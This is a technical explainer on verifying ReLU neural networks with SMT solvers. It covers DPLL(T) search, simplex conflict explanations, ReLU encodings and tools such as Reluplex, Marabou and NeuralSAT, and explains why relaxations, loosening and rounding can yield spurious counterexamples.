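# General-purpose SMT solvers for neural network verification, and why they can return spurious counterexamples

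## Verification as a satisfiability question

Neural network verification means trying to prove that a trained network behaves as required on every input in some set. The set is usually infinite, so testing cannot cover all of it. The field grew out of the older practice of proving ordinary computer programs correct, and adopted one of the main tools used there, the SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solver. An SMT solver takes a logical formula, typically one about numbers, and decides whether some choice of values for the variables makes it true. Z3, cvc5, MathSAT, Yices and dReal are general-purpose SMT solvers, meaning they were not built specifically for neural networks. Most of them use DPLL(T), in which a Boolean search proposes sets of constraints and a second component checks whether all the constraints in a set can be true at once.

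To verify a network, an engineer writes a formula that is true exactly when the network does something it should not. If the formula has no solution, the network is safe. If it has one, the solution contains a counterexample, which is an input on which the network goes wrong.

In practice, exact solvers often run out of time on such formulas, and the approximations used instead can produce "counterexamples" on which the network does nothing wrong. Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer (2024), in *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic*, encountered this problem with a family of networks that advise pilots on avoiding mid-air collisions. Approximate checking found apparent violations for the network that takes over after an advisory not to climb. An exact check of each one showed that none was real, and that the network was safe in the scenario studied, where the intruder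 is in level flight.

### Networks and specifications

A feed-forward neural network computes a function $g$ from a list of real numbers $x$, the input, to another list $y$, the output. It works in layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by fixed weights, adds fixed constants and passes each result through an activation function. In a ReLU network that function is the rectified linear unit, $\mathrm{ReLU}(t) = \max(0, t)$, which lets positive numbers through and turns negative ones into zero. Starting from $h_0 = x$, the hidden layers compute

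$$h_i = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_i h_{i-1} + b_i)$$

and the last layer normally does the same without the ReLU.

A ReLU is active when it passes its input on and inactive when it outputs zero. If the state of every ReLU is fixed, the network only multiplies by constants and adds, so it computes a single affine function (a linear function plus a constant) on all inputs that produce those states. The network as a whole is therefore piecewise affine.

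Here is a network small enough to check by hand. It has one input $x$ between −1 and 1, two hidden units and one output:

$$h_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x), \qquad h_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(-x), \qquad y = h_1 + h_2$$

The network computes $y = |x|$, because only the first unit is active when $x$ is positive, giving $y = x$, and only the second is active when $x$ is negative, giving $y = -x$.

A specification has two parts, which *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (Albarghouthi, 2021) calls the precondition and the postcondition. The precondition defines the inputs the specification covers, and the postcondition states what must be true of the output for those inputs. *Supporting Standardization of Neural Networks Verification with VNN-LIB and CoCoNet* (Demarchi, Guidotti and colleagues, 2023) gives an example from adaptive cruise control. The inputs are the car's speed (0 to 50), the relative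 speed of the car in front (−50 to 50), and the distance between the two cars (0 to 150). For all such inputs, the acceleration the network suggests must lie between −3 and 1.

Each single comparison in a specification, such as "speed ≤ 50", is an atom. An atom is linear if it only adds up constant multiples of variables and compares the sum with a constant, and a specification is linear if all its atoms are. The cruise-control one is linear. But physics does not stay linear for long. Teuber and colleagues also treat cruise control, and one of their atoms is

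$$p - \frac{v^2}{2B} \ge 0$$

where $p$ is the gap to the car in front, $v$ the speed at which the gap is closing and $B$ the strongest available braking. The fraction is the distance the car needs to shed its closing speed, so the atom amounts to "there is still room to brake". It contains a square, which makes the specification polynomial, the commonest kind of nonlinear specification. Since a ReLU network is piecewise affine, linear atoms are enough to describe the network itself. Any nonlinearity in the problem comes in with the specification.

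The distinction affects how hard the formulas are to solve. Albarghouthi explains that deciding formulas of linear real arithmetic is NP-complete, so it is hard in the worst case, though good algorithms can handle many large formulas. For formulas with polynomial atoms, the best known algorithms take doubly exponential time in the worst case. Adding functions like the exponential or the cosine makes the problem undecidable, which means no algorithm can settle every case.

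For the small network, take one property of each kind:

- **Property A** (linear): $y \le 1$.
- **Property B** (nonlinear): $y \ge x^2$.

Both are true for every $x$ between −1 and 1. A is obvious, since $|x|$ never exceeds 1 there. For B, the difference between the two sides is $|x| - x^2 = |x|(1 - |x|)$, a product of two factors that are never negative on this range. The difference is largest at $x = \pm\tfrac12$, where it is only a quarter, and it is exactly zero at −1, 0 and 1. At those three points B holds with nothing to spare. (A has no slack either at −1 and 1, where $y$ equals 1.)

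### The query and its three answers

A specification is a claim about every allowed input, and a solver looks for one solution. Verification therefore turns the claim round and searches for an input that breaks it. With $P$ for the precondition and $Q$ for the postcondition, the formula is

$$P(x) \;\wedge\; y = g(x) \;\wedge\; \neg Q(x, y)$$

where $\wedge$ means "and" and $\neg$ means "not". This is the query: an allowed input, the network's output on it, and a violation. *Proof-Carrying Verification for ReLU Networks via Rational Certificates* (2025) sets out the correspondence as a definition with one consequence: the network is safe on the chosen inputs if and only if the query has no solution. In a query for an actual solver, $y = g(x)$ stands for a long list of constraints, one or more per neuron. For property A of the small network the whole thing is

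$$-1 \le x \le 1 \;\wedge\; h_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x) \;\wedge\; h_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(-x) \;\wedge\; y = h_1 + h_2 \;\wedge\; y > 1$$

and for property B the last constraint becomes $y < x^2$.

The negated requirement must use the strict inequality $y > 1$. With $y \ge 1$, the query would have a solution at $x = 1$, where the network satisfies A. Negation also turns *and* into *or*. The cruise-control requirement was that the acceleration is at least −3 *and* at most 1, so its violation is that the acceleration is below −3 *or* above 1. A specification with many parts can turn into a query with many separate cases. The queries that Teuber and colleagues obtained for the collision-avoidance networks had up to 112 distinct atoms.

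Most general-purpose solvers read queries in SMT-LIB, the common input language that Barrett, Fontaine and Tinelli (2026), in *The SMT-LIB Standard*, define. Tools built for neural networks have mostly used VNN-LIB 1.0, which borrows a subset of SMT-LIB for the property and leaves the network in a separate file, in the ONNX format for trained models. (Roy, Antony and colleagues (2026), in *VNN-LIB 2.0*, define its more expressive successor.)

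*Sat*, one of a solver's three possible answers, means that the query has a solution, and the solver can print the values. *Learning to Split* (2025) gives a toy example in which the solution is easy to check. The network is $g(x_1, x_2) = -\mathrm{ReLU}(2x_1) + \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2)$, with $x_1$ between −1 and 1 and $x_2$ between 0 and 1, and the undesirable behaviour is an output of −0.5 or less. The reported point is (0.3, 0.7). The first ReLU gives 0.6 and the second gives 0 because its input is −0.4. The output is therefore −0.6, which is below −0.5, so the violation is real.

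*Unsat* means that no solution exists. This is a much stronger claim than *sat*, and it doesn't come with a solution that a user can plug in and check. *A Unified View of Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (Bunel, Turkaslan and colleagues, 2018) stressed the difference between proving that no counterexample can exist and merely failing to find one. Only the first counts as unsat. A user must either trust the solver or ask it for a proof that a separate program can check. Some solvers, including cvc5, can produce such proofs.

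*Unknown* means that the solver stopped without determining whether the formula is satisfiable. The cvc5 tutorial page *SMT Solver Outputs* gives two possible reasons: the procedure may be unable to decide every formula of that kind, or the solver may have hit a limit on time or some other resource. An unknown is disappointing for a user but is not an error, and VNN-COMP, the field's annual competition, scores it accordingly. According to *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026), a correct answer earned 10 points, an unknown or a timeout earned none, and a wrong answer lost 150.

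A verification method is sound if every proof it reports is right, meaning it never returns unsat when a counterexample exists. It is complete if it always reaches the right answer, given enough time. Soundness alone is easy to achieve, since a program that returned unknown on every query would be sound. Albarghouthi applies the same terms to the formula that encodes the network. A sound encoding includes all of the network's behaviour, so an unsat result also holds for the real network. A complete encoding adds no behaviour that the network lacks, so a sat result carries over too.

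### Spurious counterexamples

Suppose that a tool reports the pair $(x, y)$ as a counterexample. The pair is genuine if $x$ is an allowed input, $y$ is the network's output on $x$, and the original violation condition is true at that point. If any of these fails, the counterexample is spurious. Property A of the small network is enough to show each way of failing:

- (0.5, 1.2) is spurious because the network's output on 0.5 is 0.5.
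- (2, 2) is spurious because 2 is not an allowed input, although the network would indeed output 2 there.
- (1, 1) has an allowed input and the correct output, but the violation condition is $y > 1$, and 1 is not greater than 1.

A tool may replace the specification with an easier one and report a point that satisfies the replacement. Under this definition, the point is still spurious if it fails the user's original condition.

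In the first case, the pair has the wrong $y$, but the network's true output on $x$ may also violate the property. The reported pair is then spurious even though the input does produce a violation, so it makes sense to discard the reported output and run the network on $x$, as the VNN-COMP organisers do. Running the network raises another difficulty because, as Roy and colleagues note, networks typically execute in finite-precision floating-point arithmetic, while solvers often treat them as functions on the real numbers. Except where floating-point arithmetic is the issue, "the network's output" here means the exact real value $g(x)$.

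Many spurious counterexamples come from relaxing constraints. A relaxation replaces a constraint with one that is easier to solve and admits every solution of the original, and possibly more. The solution set $S$ of the exact query is therefore contained in the solution set $S'$ of the relaxed query. Any real violation is in $S$ and hence in $S'$. If the solver finds that $S'$ is empty, there is no violation. If $S'$ is not empty, the solver may return a solution outside $S$, which is a spurious counterexample.

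Elsaleh, Davis and colleagues (2026) apply the safe half of this argument in *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts*. They prove that a combination of ReLU states that is impossible under one query stays impossible under any stricter query on the same network. Their verifier can therefore carry ruled-out combinations from one query to the next, which made it up to 1.9 times faster.

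The sigmoid $\sigma$ is a smooth S-shaped activation function with values between 0 and 1. Linear arithmetic cannot express its curve, so Albarghouthi's textbook encloses the curve in boxes. For every input above 1, this relaxed encoding allows any output between 0.73 and 1. It is enough to prove that outputs stay above 0.7 for inputs between 3 and 5, because the query for a violation is unsat. The stronger claim that outputs stay above 0.9 for the same inputs is also true, since $\sigma(3)$ is about 0.95, but its relaxed query has solutions, such as input 4 with output 0.75. This counterexample is spurious because $\sigma(4)$ is about 0.98.

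The guarantee holds only if the relaxation keeps every real violation. The textbook's box for inputs of −1 or less has its upper edge at 0.26, but $\sigma(-1)$ is about 0.269. As printed, with two digits, the encoding therefore excludes a small part of the real curve and could miss a violation there. A working tool would have to round that edge up. Similarly, a replacement for $x^2$ in property B's violation condition, $y < x^2$, must lie on or above the parabola, because one that dips below it shrinks the set of violations.

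A verifier can use relaxations without reporting spurious counterexamples, and many complete verifiers use them constantly. Bunel and colleagues describe the usual method, branch and bound. If the relaxed problem has no solution, the verifier discards that part of the search. If it has one, the verifier treats the question as unresolved and splits the problem into smaller parts. Spurious counterexamples can arise when a tool stops before splitting and reports the relaxed problem's solution as a counterexample.

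Spurious counterexamples have three sources. The first is approximation, where a tool replaces a curved constraint with straight-edged ones that enclose it. The second is loosening, where a solver accepts a point that violates the constraints by a small amount. This especially affects properties with no slack, and B has none at three points. The third is rounding, where floating-point error changes the result of a comparison. An exact solver working on an exact encoding avoids all three, so every solution it returns is an allowed input for which the network's true output violates the property. However, it is slower, and on a network of realistic size it tends to time out or return "unknown".

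## How DPLL(T) searches a ReLU network

Exact solvers run out of time largely because of the ReLUs. If every ReLU had a known state, a query would be a plain list of linear constraints, which a computer can check quickly. A general-purpose solver has no built-in notion of a ReLU, so the engineer has to write each one as a choice between two cases. For the first ReLU of the small network, the choice is

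$$(x \ge 0 \wedge h_1 = x)\ \vee\ (x < 0 \wedge h_1 = 0)$$

where $\vee$ means "or". In DPLL(T), a SAT solver, which handles only true-or-false variables, runs the Boolean search, and a theory solver checks the arithmetic.

### The search loop

The solver begins by building the Boolean skeleton, in which a true-or-false variable replaces each atom. Let $a_1$ stand for $x \ge 0$, meaning that the first ReLU is active, and $a_2$ for $-x \ge 0$, meaning that the second is. The first ReLU then becomes two clauses. (A clause is a list of alternatives, at least one of which must be true.)

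$$(\neg a_1 \vee h_1 = x)\ \wedge\ (a_1 \vee h_1 = 0)$$

To the SAT solver, the two equations are just more variables.

The SAT solver starts by making a decision, which means picking a variable and guessing its value, say $a_1$ true. Unit propagation then applies the rule that if all the alternatives in a clause but one are false, the last one must be true. Here, that forces $h_1 = x$. The theory solver then checks whether any real numbers satisfy all the constraints chosen so far. If some do, the SAT solver makes another decision, unless every variable already has a value, in which case the answer is sat.

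If no values satisfy the constraints, the theory solver returns a conflict explanation, which is a small subset of the constraints that cannot all hold. The SAT solver then adds to the skeleton a learned clause that requires at least one of these constraints to be false. The clause follows from the query, so it never changes the answer, but it stops the search from trying the same combination again.

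Learned clauses also determine how far the search goes back after a contradiction. *A DPLL(T) Framework for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (Duong, Nguyen and Dwyer, 2023) gives an example with five variables. If $v_1$ is true, so is $v_2$, and if $v_2$ is true, so is $v_4$. If $v_1$ is true and $v_5$ is false, $v_3$ must be true. Finally, $v_3$ and $v_4$ cannot both be true. Suppose the solver's third decision made $v_5$ false and its sixth made $v_1$ true. Unit propagation then makes both $v_3$ and $v_4$ true, which is a contradiction. Tracing the forced values backwards shows that the fourth and fifth decisions did not contribute to it. The solver learns the clause $\neg v_1 \vee v_5$, undoes everything after the third decision (backjumping) and immediately sets $v_1$ to false. A simpler search would reverse only the sixth decision, and could run into the same contradiction again after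 changing the fifth or the fourth.

### How simplex finds a contradiction

For linear constraints, the theory solver is usually a version of the simplex method. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) presents this method as a few rules. Simplex stores a set of equations, each with one variable alone on its left-hand side, and a current value, lower bound and upper bound for every variable. The current values always satisfy the equations but may violate the bounds.

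When a left-hand variable is out of bounds, simplex searches the right-hand side of its equation for a variable that has room to move in a helpful direction. It then pivots, rearranging the equation so that the two variables swap sides, and moves the first variable back to its bound. This may push another variable out of bounds, so the process repeats. If no right-hand variable has room to move in a helpful direction, the constraints contradict each other.

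Take property A with the first ReLU active and the second inactive. The constraints that matter are $x \le 1$, $h_1 = x$, $h_2 = 0$, $y = h_1 + h_2$ and $y > 1$. (There are also lower bounds on $x$, but they play no part.) To turn $h_1 = x$ into a bound, simplex introduces $s = h_1 - x$ and requires $s$ to be 0. The starting equations are

$$y = h_1 + h_2, \qquad s = h_1 - x$$

and every value starts at 0. The output $y$ is too small. Since $h_2$ must stay at 0, only $h_1$ can rise, so simplex swaps $y$ and $h_1$ and moves $y$ to just above 1. The other equation is now $s = y - h_2 - x$, which makes $s$ too large. Only $x$ has room to correct that, and another swap gives

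$$x = y - h_2 - s$$

With $s$ back at 0, $x$ is just above 1, which breaks its upper bound. To lower $x$, simplex would have to lower $y$ or raise $h_2$ or $s$, but all three are at their limits, so there is no solution. This last equation gives the bounds responsible: $x \le 1$, $y > 1$, $h_2 \le 0$ and $s \le 0$. The explanation leaves out the lower bounds on $x$ because they play no part in the conflict.

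The general principle behind this is Farkas' lemma. If a set of linear constraints has no solution, some weighted sum of them is an impossible statement, such as "0 is greater than 0". The constraints with nonzero weights form the explanation, because the others contribute nothing to the contradiction.

### The four activation patterns of property A

The small network has two ReLUs, so it has four activation patterns, and each contradicts the query for property A. The table lists the resulting clauses in terms of $a_1$ and $a_2$.

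| First ReLU | Second ReLU | Consequence | Learned clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| active | active | $y = x - x = 0$ | $\neg a_1 \vee \neg a_2$ |
| active | inactive | $y = x \le 1$ | $\neg a_1 \vee a_2$ |
| inactive | active | $y = -x \le 1$ | $a_1 \vee \neg a_2$ |
| inactive | inactive | $x < 0$ and $x > 0$ | $a_1 \vee a_2$ |

Suppose the solver first guesses that $a_1$ is true. The theory solver finds no contradiction, because nothing yet restricts $h_2$. The solver then guesses that $a_2$ is true, reaches the contradiction $y = 0$ and learns $\neg a_1 \vee \neg a_2$. It goes back to the first decision, where the new clause forces $a_2$ to be false. This also leads to a contradiction, and the solver learns $\neg a_1 \vee a_2$. Together, the two clauses mean that $a_1$ cannot be true, whatever the value of $a_2$, so the solver permanently sets $a_1$ to false.

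Now $x$ is negative, so the theory solver can infer that $a_2$ is true without guessing. This is called theory propagation, and the clause $a_1 \vee a_2$ records the reason for it. In the remaining pattern, $y = -x$, which is at most 1. No options are left, so the answer is unsat and property A holds.

### The triangle relaxation

Property A has a shorter proof, with no cases at all. Suppose that the input $t$ of a ReLU lies between $l$ and $u$, with $l$ negative and $u$ positive. The output $h$ then satisfies

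$$h \ge 0, \qquad h \ge t, \qquad h \le \frac{u\,(t - l)}{u - l}$$

On a graph, these three lines enclose a triangle that contains the bent line of the ReLU. This is the triangle relaxation. Both ReLUs of the small network have inputs between −1 and 1, so the third inequality gives $h_1 \le (x+1)/2$ and $h_2 \le (1-x)/2$. Adding them gives

$$y = h_1 + h_2 \le \frac{x+1}{2} + \frac{1-x}{2} = 1$$

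A general-purpose solver does not find this proof. Before its first decision, the only constraints in force are the range of $x$, the sum for $y$ and $y > 1$. None of these connects $h_1$ to $x$, so the theory solver accepts values like $x = 0$, $h_1 = 2$, $h_2 = 0$ and the SAT solver has to start guessing. If the engineer adds the triangle inequalities to the query by hand, the first theory check returns unsat.

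*Harnessing Neuron Stability to Improve DNN Verification* (Duong, Xu and colleagues, 2024) uses another exact way of writing a ReLU. It includes a variable $a$, which is 1 for an active ReLU and 0 for an inactive one, and the constraints $h \le a u$ and $h \le t - l(1-a)$. If $a$ may instead take any value between 0 and 1, eliminating it from the two inequalities leaves exactly the slanted edge of the triangle.

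The triangles are not always tight enough to prove a true property. If the small network's output were $h_1 - h_2$, it would always equal $x$. At $x = 0$, however, the triangles allow $h_1 = \tfrac12$ and $h_2 = 0$, which gives an output of $\tfrac12$. To prove that the output never exceeds $x$, a verifier would have to split at least one ReLU into its two cases.

### Solvers built for networks

Reluplex, Katz and colleagues' solver, extends simplex to handle ReLU constraints. Each ReLU has an input variable and an output variable. Simplex already allows variables to violate their bounds temporarily. Reluplex also allows the output variable to differ temporarily from the ReLU of the input variable, then corrects the mismatch.

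The worked example in that paper uses the same equations as the small network, with $x$ between 0 and 1 and the output $y$ between 0.5 and 1. All values start at 0. Reluplex raises $y$ to 0.5, which also raises $h_1$ to 0.5. The first ReLU is now inconsistent, because its output is 0.5 and its input is still 0. Reluplex raises the input to 0.5, which requires raising $x$ to 0.5 as well. The second ReLU's input then falls to −0.5, which is consistent with its output of 0. Every constraint now holds, so Reluplex returns sat without having to choose a state for either ReLU.

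Repairs could go on forever, so Reluplex splits a ReLU into its two cases after repairing it five times, a threshold Katz and colleagues chose by experiment. The theory solver hands a case split to the SAT solver only when it needs one, a technique called splitting on demand. Reluplex also keeps tightening the bounds on each variable, and if a ReLU's input can no longer be negative, the ReLU must be active. After splitting about 10% of the ReLUs, Katz and colleagues often found that tighter bounds settled all the rest. *Toward Scalable Verification for Safety-Critical Deep Networks* (Kuper, Katz and colleagues, 2018) concluded that researchers should build theory solvers for networks instead of treating SMT solvers as black boxes.

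Marabou began as a reimplementation of Reluplex, and *Marabou 2.0* (Wu, Isac and colleagues, 2024) describes its later changes. Each ReLU now has an extra variable equal to its output minus its input. Setting this variable to zero makes the ReLU active, and setting the output to zero makes it inactive. A case split therefore changes only bounds and adds no equations, which cut the running time of simplex by more than half. Marabou now also adds up the amounts by which the current values violate the ReLUs and tries to reduce the total to zero within the relaxed constraints, instead of repairing the ReLUs one by one. A point where the total is zero satisfies every ReLU exactly. Marabou also recomputes bounds through the whole network each time the search reaches a new state.

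NeuralSAT, by Duong, Nguyen and Dwyer, stays closer to ordinary DPLL(T). It has one Boolean variable for each ReLU, and it keeps clause learning. Its theory solver combines linear programming with bounds on neurons, which it gets from relaxations like the triangle. The paper's main example is a network with inputs $x_1$ between −1 and 1 and $x_2$ between −2 and 2:

$$h_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(-0.5x_1 + 0.5x_2 + 1), \quad h_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 - 1), \quad y = -h_1 + h_2 - 1$$

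The property to prove is $y \le 0$. The initial bounds give only $y \le 1$, so NeuralSAT guesses that the second ReLU is inactive. The bound drops to $y \le -1$, which rules out a violation, and NeuralSAT learns that the second ReLU must be active. That means $x_1 + x_2 > 1$, so $h_1$ is at least 0.5 and the first ReLU must be active too. With both states fixed, linear programming also finds no violation, so NeuralSAT returns unsat, having covered all four activation patterns with one guess.

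During this search, NeuralSAT returns sat only when it has set every ReLU to active or inactive and the linear program has a solution. Its relaxations therefore cannot produce a spurious counterexample, though rounding errors might.

### How much clause learning helps

Duong, Nguyen and Dwyer designed NeuralSAT in response to what they saw as a mistake in Reluplex and a similar early tool, Planet. Both tools moved the ReLU cases out of the Boolean skeleton and into the theory solver. In Duong and colleagues' view, this sacrificed the techniques that make SMT solvers scale: clause learning, theory propagation and restarts. (A restart abandons the current decisions and begins again, but keeps the learned clauses.)

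This is only partly true of Reluplex, which did analyse conflicts and backjump. Katz and colleagues describe a case in which the fifth of eight nested splits causes a contradiction that the solver detects only after the eighth, so it can undo the last three at once. But this line of solvers did lack clause learning for a long time. In 2024, Wu and colleagues still called full clause learning in Marabou an ongoing effort. Splitting on demand doesn't seem to rule out clause learning, since the SAT solver receives the splits and could learn from them.

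The NeuralSAT experiments do not measure what clause learning contributes. On 60 hard image-classification problems, the full version solved 20 more than a version without restarts, an increase of 53%, but both versions learned clauses. Duong, Nguyen and Dwyer argue plausibly that restarting without learned clauses would be little better than rerunning the tool with a different random seed, but they did not test this.

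*Harnessing Neuron Stability* gives a more detailed comparison on 51 hard problems. It adds parallel search and "stabilization", which solves small optimization problems to find ReLUs that can be in only one state at that point in the search.

| Configuration | Problems solved (of 51) |
|---|---|
| NeuralSAT | 4 |
| with stabilization | 6 |
| with parallel search | 14 |
| with parallel search and restarts | 17 |
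| with parallel search and stabilization | 38 |
| with all three | 48 |

Clause learning was again on throughout. Most of the improvement came from combining parallel search with a better theory solver, though adding restarts at the end helped solve another 10 problems. With these additions, NeuralSAT has become one of the strongest verifiers. Duong, Nguyen and Dwyer report in *NeuralSAT* that the tool proved 1,296 properties on the VNN-COMP 2024 benchmarks, compared with 1,298 for the competition's winner, α-β-CROWN.

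The 2023 paper also makes a theoretical case for clause learning. In a network with 62,464 ReLUs, the learned clauses involved 16 of them on average, so one clause could rule out up to $2^{62448}$ activation patterns, which is only one in every $2^{16}$, or 65,536. The length of the clauses matters more than this count, because each ReLU that a solver can drop from a clause doubles the number of patterns the clause excludes.

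Later work on Marabou has focused on finding short clauses. *DeepCDCL* (2024) added clause learning to Marabou, using a separate linear programming solver to search for the constraints that caused a conflict. *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* (2022) had already suggested taking the clause directly from the weights in Farkas' lemma. Isac, Refaeli and colleagues (2025) implemented this in *PICID*, with Marabou as the theory solver for an existing SAT solver, CaDiCaL.

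Their example shows how it works. The network has three inputs between 0 and 1 and computes

$$o = \mathrm{ReLU}(2i_2 + i_3) - \mathrm{ReLU}(i_1 - i_2)$$

and the query requires $o \le -2$. If the second term's ReLU is active, then $o \ge 3i_2 + i_3 - i_1$, which is never below −1. The weights show that the proof uses only one decision, the one that made this ReLU active. The learned clause therefore mentions no other ReLU.

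PICID significantly outperformed a version of Marabou that produces the same kind of proofs. However, PICID also uses a different rule to choose which ReLU to split next, so clause learning may not account for the whole difference. The speed-up that Elsaleh and colleagues got from reusing learned conflicts is more direct evidence that the clauses are useful.

*Learning Lookahead Lemmas for Neural Network Verification* (Davis and Wu, 2026) looks for clauses before the search begins. The method puts each undecided ReLU into each of its two states, tightens the bounds and records which other ReLUs this forces. It uses these implications to shorten the clauses that the solver learns later. Added to PICID, the method raised the number of unsat answers from 99 to 124 on collision-avoidance networks and from 102 to 137 on digit-recognition networks. It found slightly fewer counterexamples on a set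 of language networks (575 instead of 596), which Davis and Wu attribute to the changed order of the search. In α-β-CROWN, which now learns clauses of its own, the method gained only one to four proofs on each of four benchmarks.

Clause learning probably helps, and short clauses help more. NeuralSAT was built to demonstrate this, but its measured gains come from other techniques used alongside clause learning.

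### The worst case and the usual case

A network with $N$ ReLUs has $2^N$ activation patterns, and no known method avoids exponential time on every network. Katz and colleagues proved that the verification problem is NP-complete even when the specification contains only linear constraints on inputs and outputs. It is in NP because a proposed counterexample can be checked by running the network on it. To show that it is also NP-hard, they translate 3-SAT, a standard hard problem, into a network. A 3-SAT problem is to decide whether some choice of true and false values satisfies every clause in a list, where each clause has three alternatives.

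With 1 for true and 0 for false, one ReLU is enough to compute "or":

$$1 - \mathrm{ReLU}\bigl(1 - (q_1 + q_2 + q_3)\bigr)$$

This is 1 if any of the three values is 1, and 0 otherwise. The negation of $q$ is $1 - q$. The network adds up the results for all $n$ clauses, and the query requires the sum to be $n$.

The inputs of a network are real numbers, so the proof also needs a constraint that forces them to be 0 or 1. The printed proof requires $\mathrm{ReLU}(\varepsilon - x) + \mathrm{ReLU}(x - 1 + \varepsilon)$ to lie between 0 and a small number $\varepsilon$, but every $x$ between 0 and 1 meets that condition. The theorem still holds, because a simple fix is to require $x - \mathrm{ReLU}(2x - 1)$ to be zero. This expression equals the smaller of $x$ and $1 - x$, so it is zero only when $x$ is 0 or 1.

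Solvers usually examine only a tiny fraction of the activation patterns. Katz and colleagues tested Reluplex on prototype networks for ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Each network has 300 ReLUs and so about $10^{90}$ activation patterns. Reluplex proved that 42 of the networks never report "clear of conflict" in certain situations where another aircraft is directly ahead. The proofs took 52,080 splits in total, or about 1,240 per network.

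Three things reduce the number of patterns the solver must check. Many patterns correspond to no input at all, like the one in the small network with both ReLUs inactive. Fixing one ReLU's state tightens the bounds on others, which often settles their states too. A contradiction among the states of a few ReLUs rules out every pattern that contains those states. How much this helps depends on the query, and large input regions tend to be harder because they leave more ReLUs undecided. Reluplex timed out while checking whether one ACAS Xu network never advises a strong turn when the vertical separation is large. Katz and colleagues attributed the difficulty to the large input region and to that particular network.

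## Encoding a network as a formula, and what it costs

A ReLU has several exact encodings in the arithmetic and logic that general-purpose solvers accept. Some let a solver deduce more than others before it starts guessing.

### Ways to write a ReLU

Let $t$ be the input of a ReLU and $h$ its output. The shortest encoding uses if-then-else, which SMT-LIB abbreviates to `ite`. Katz and colleagues used it when they tested general-purpose solvers:

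```
(assert (= h (ite (>= t 0) t 0)))
```

This line requires $h$ to equal $t$ if $t$ is at least 0, and to equal 0 otherwise. *MUC-G4* (Li and Li, 2025) instead writes the active and inactive cases as a disjunction, as in the DPLL(T) example for the small network. The two forms differ only in notation, because both reduce to the same two clauses.

Mixed-integer solvers such as Gurobi handle linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers. The usual encoding for them, called big-M, again uses a variable $a$ that is 1 for an active ReLU and 0 for an inactive one, but puts a large constant $M$ in place of the ReLU's bounds:

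$$h \ge 0, \qquad h \ge t, \qquad h \le M a, \qquad h \le t + M(1 - a)$$

With $a = 1$, the last inequality becomes $h \le t$, so $h$ must equal $t$. With $a = 0$, the third becomes $h \le 0$, so $h$ must be 0 and $t$ cannot be positive. In each case, the other of these two inequalities has no effect if $M$ is large enough.

Choosing $M$ takes some care. If it is too small, the formula excludes real behaviour of the network and the solver may return a false proof. If it is too large, the formula is exact but nearly useless as a guide. A mixed-integer solver starts by letting $a$ take any value between 0 and 1, and adding the last two inequalities shows what remains:

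$$h \le \frac{t + M}{2}$$

For the ReLUs of the small network, $M = 1$ is enough, and the bound is $(t+1)/2$, the slanted edge of the triangle relaxation. With $M = 1000$, the bound would allow a ReLU with input 0 to output 500. A large $M$ also magnifies rounding errors. If $M$ is a million and a floating-point solver accepts $a = 0.00001$ as zero, a ReLU that should be inactive can output 10.

SMT solvers can benefit from a similar change. The conditions $h \ge 0$ and $h \ge t$ hold in both states of a ReLU, so only the upper limit on $h$ needs a choice:

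$$h \ge 0 \ \wedge\ h \ge t \ \wedge\ (h \le 0 \vee h \le t)$$

The theory solver can now use two sides of the triangle before the first guess. Li and Li start with all three sides. When these constraints are too loose, they pick a ReLU and make it exact by also requiring $h \le t$ if $t \ge 0$, and $h \le 0$ if $t < 0$.

### The size of the formula

A layer with $n$ ReLUs and $m$ inputs needs $n$ variables for the weighted sums and another $n$ for the outputs. Each sum requires an equation with $m$ weights. In the if-then-else encoding, each ReLU adds one disjunction and three atoms: $t \ge 0$, $h = t$ and $h = 0$. An ACAS Xu network has five inputs, six hidden layers of 50 ReLUs each, and five outputs that are plain weighted sums.

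| | One layer | ACAS Xu network |
|---|---|---|
| Real variables | $2n$ | 610 |
| Equations for weighted sums | $n$ | 305 |
| Weights in these equations | $nm$ | 13,000 |
| Atoms for the ReLUs | $3n$ | 900 |
| Disjunctions | $n$ | 300 |

The ACAS Xu column includes the inputs and outputs. Limits on the five inputs add ten atoms, and the property usually adds a few more. The big-M version has no disjunctions but needs 300 zero-or-one variables and 1,200 inequalities.

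The 300 disjunctions here give only 600 clauses, a small formula for SAT solvers, which routinely handle industrial problems with millions. The formula is still hard to solve because each guess causes a lot of work and the solver learns little from it.

### Where the time goes

The biggest problem is splitting into cases without bounds on the neurons' values. As we saw with property A, the if-then-else encoding doesn't restrict a ReLU's output while its state is still open. Suppose we want to check whether the "clear of conflict" score of an ACAS Xu network can exceed 1,500, as in one of the properties that Katz and colleagues checked. The score is a weighted sum of the 50 ReLU outputs in the last hidden layer. If even one of those ReLUs is still open, its output can take whatever value pushes the score above 1,500, so the theory solver finds no contradiction with that condition.

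The solver therefore has to decide whether each of the 50 ReLUs is active before the condition can rule anything out. Any clause the solver then learns from the condition mentions all 50 ReLUs and excludes at most one in $2^{50}$ activation patterns, so clause learning can do little to reduce the search. Katz and colleagues found that the exponential number of cases was a problem in practice as well as in theory, and concluded that this approach suits only very small networks.

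Long equations are a separate difficulty for simplex. Constraints from ordinary programs often relate two or three variables, but a typical equation in an ACAS Xu network relates 51. When simplex pivots, it solves one equation for a variable and substitutes the result into every other equation that contains that variable, so long equations make other equations long. If the encoding gives each difference $h - t$ its own variable, as in the simplex example for property A, there are 605 equations with 305 variables on the right-hand side. Once most of the coefficients are nonzero, a single pivot can change about 185,000 of them, and a large network can require millions of pivots.

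Exact arithmetic makes each of those changes slower. SMT solvers typically store coefficients as fractions, to avoid rounding errors. The weights of a trained network are floating-point numbers, and as fractions they are unwieldy: the 32-bit number closest to 0.1 is

$$\frac{13{,}421{,}773}{134{,}217{,}728}$$

Multiplying two such fractions roughly doubles their length. Pivots also involve division, which leaves denominators that are no longer powers of two and rarely cancel. After 50 pivots, a coefficient may be a ratio of two numbers with more than a thousand binary digits each, whereas a standard double-precision number always uses 64 bits. Katz and colleagues put the slowdown from exact arithmetic at a factor of ten or more. An engineer can shorten the fractions by rounding the weights before encoding them, but the solver then verifies a slightly different network.

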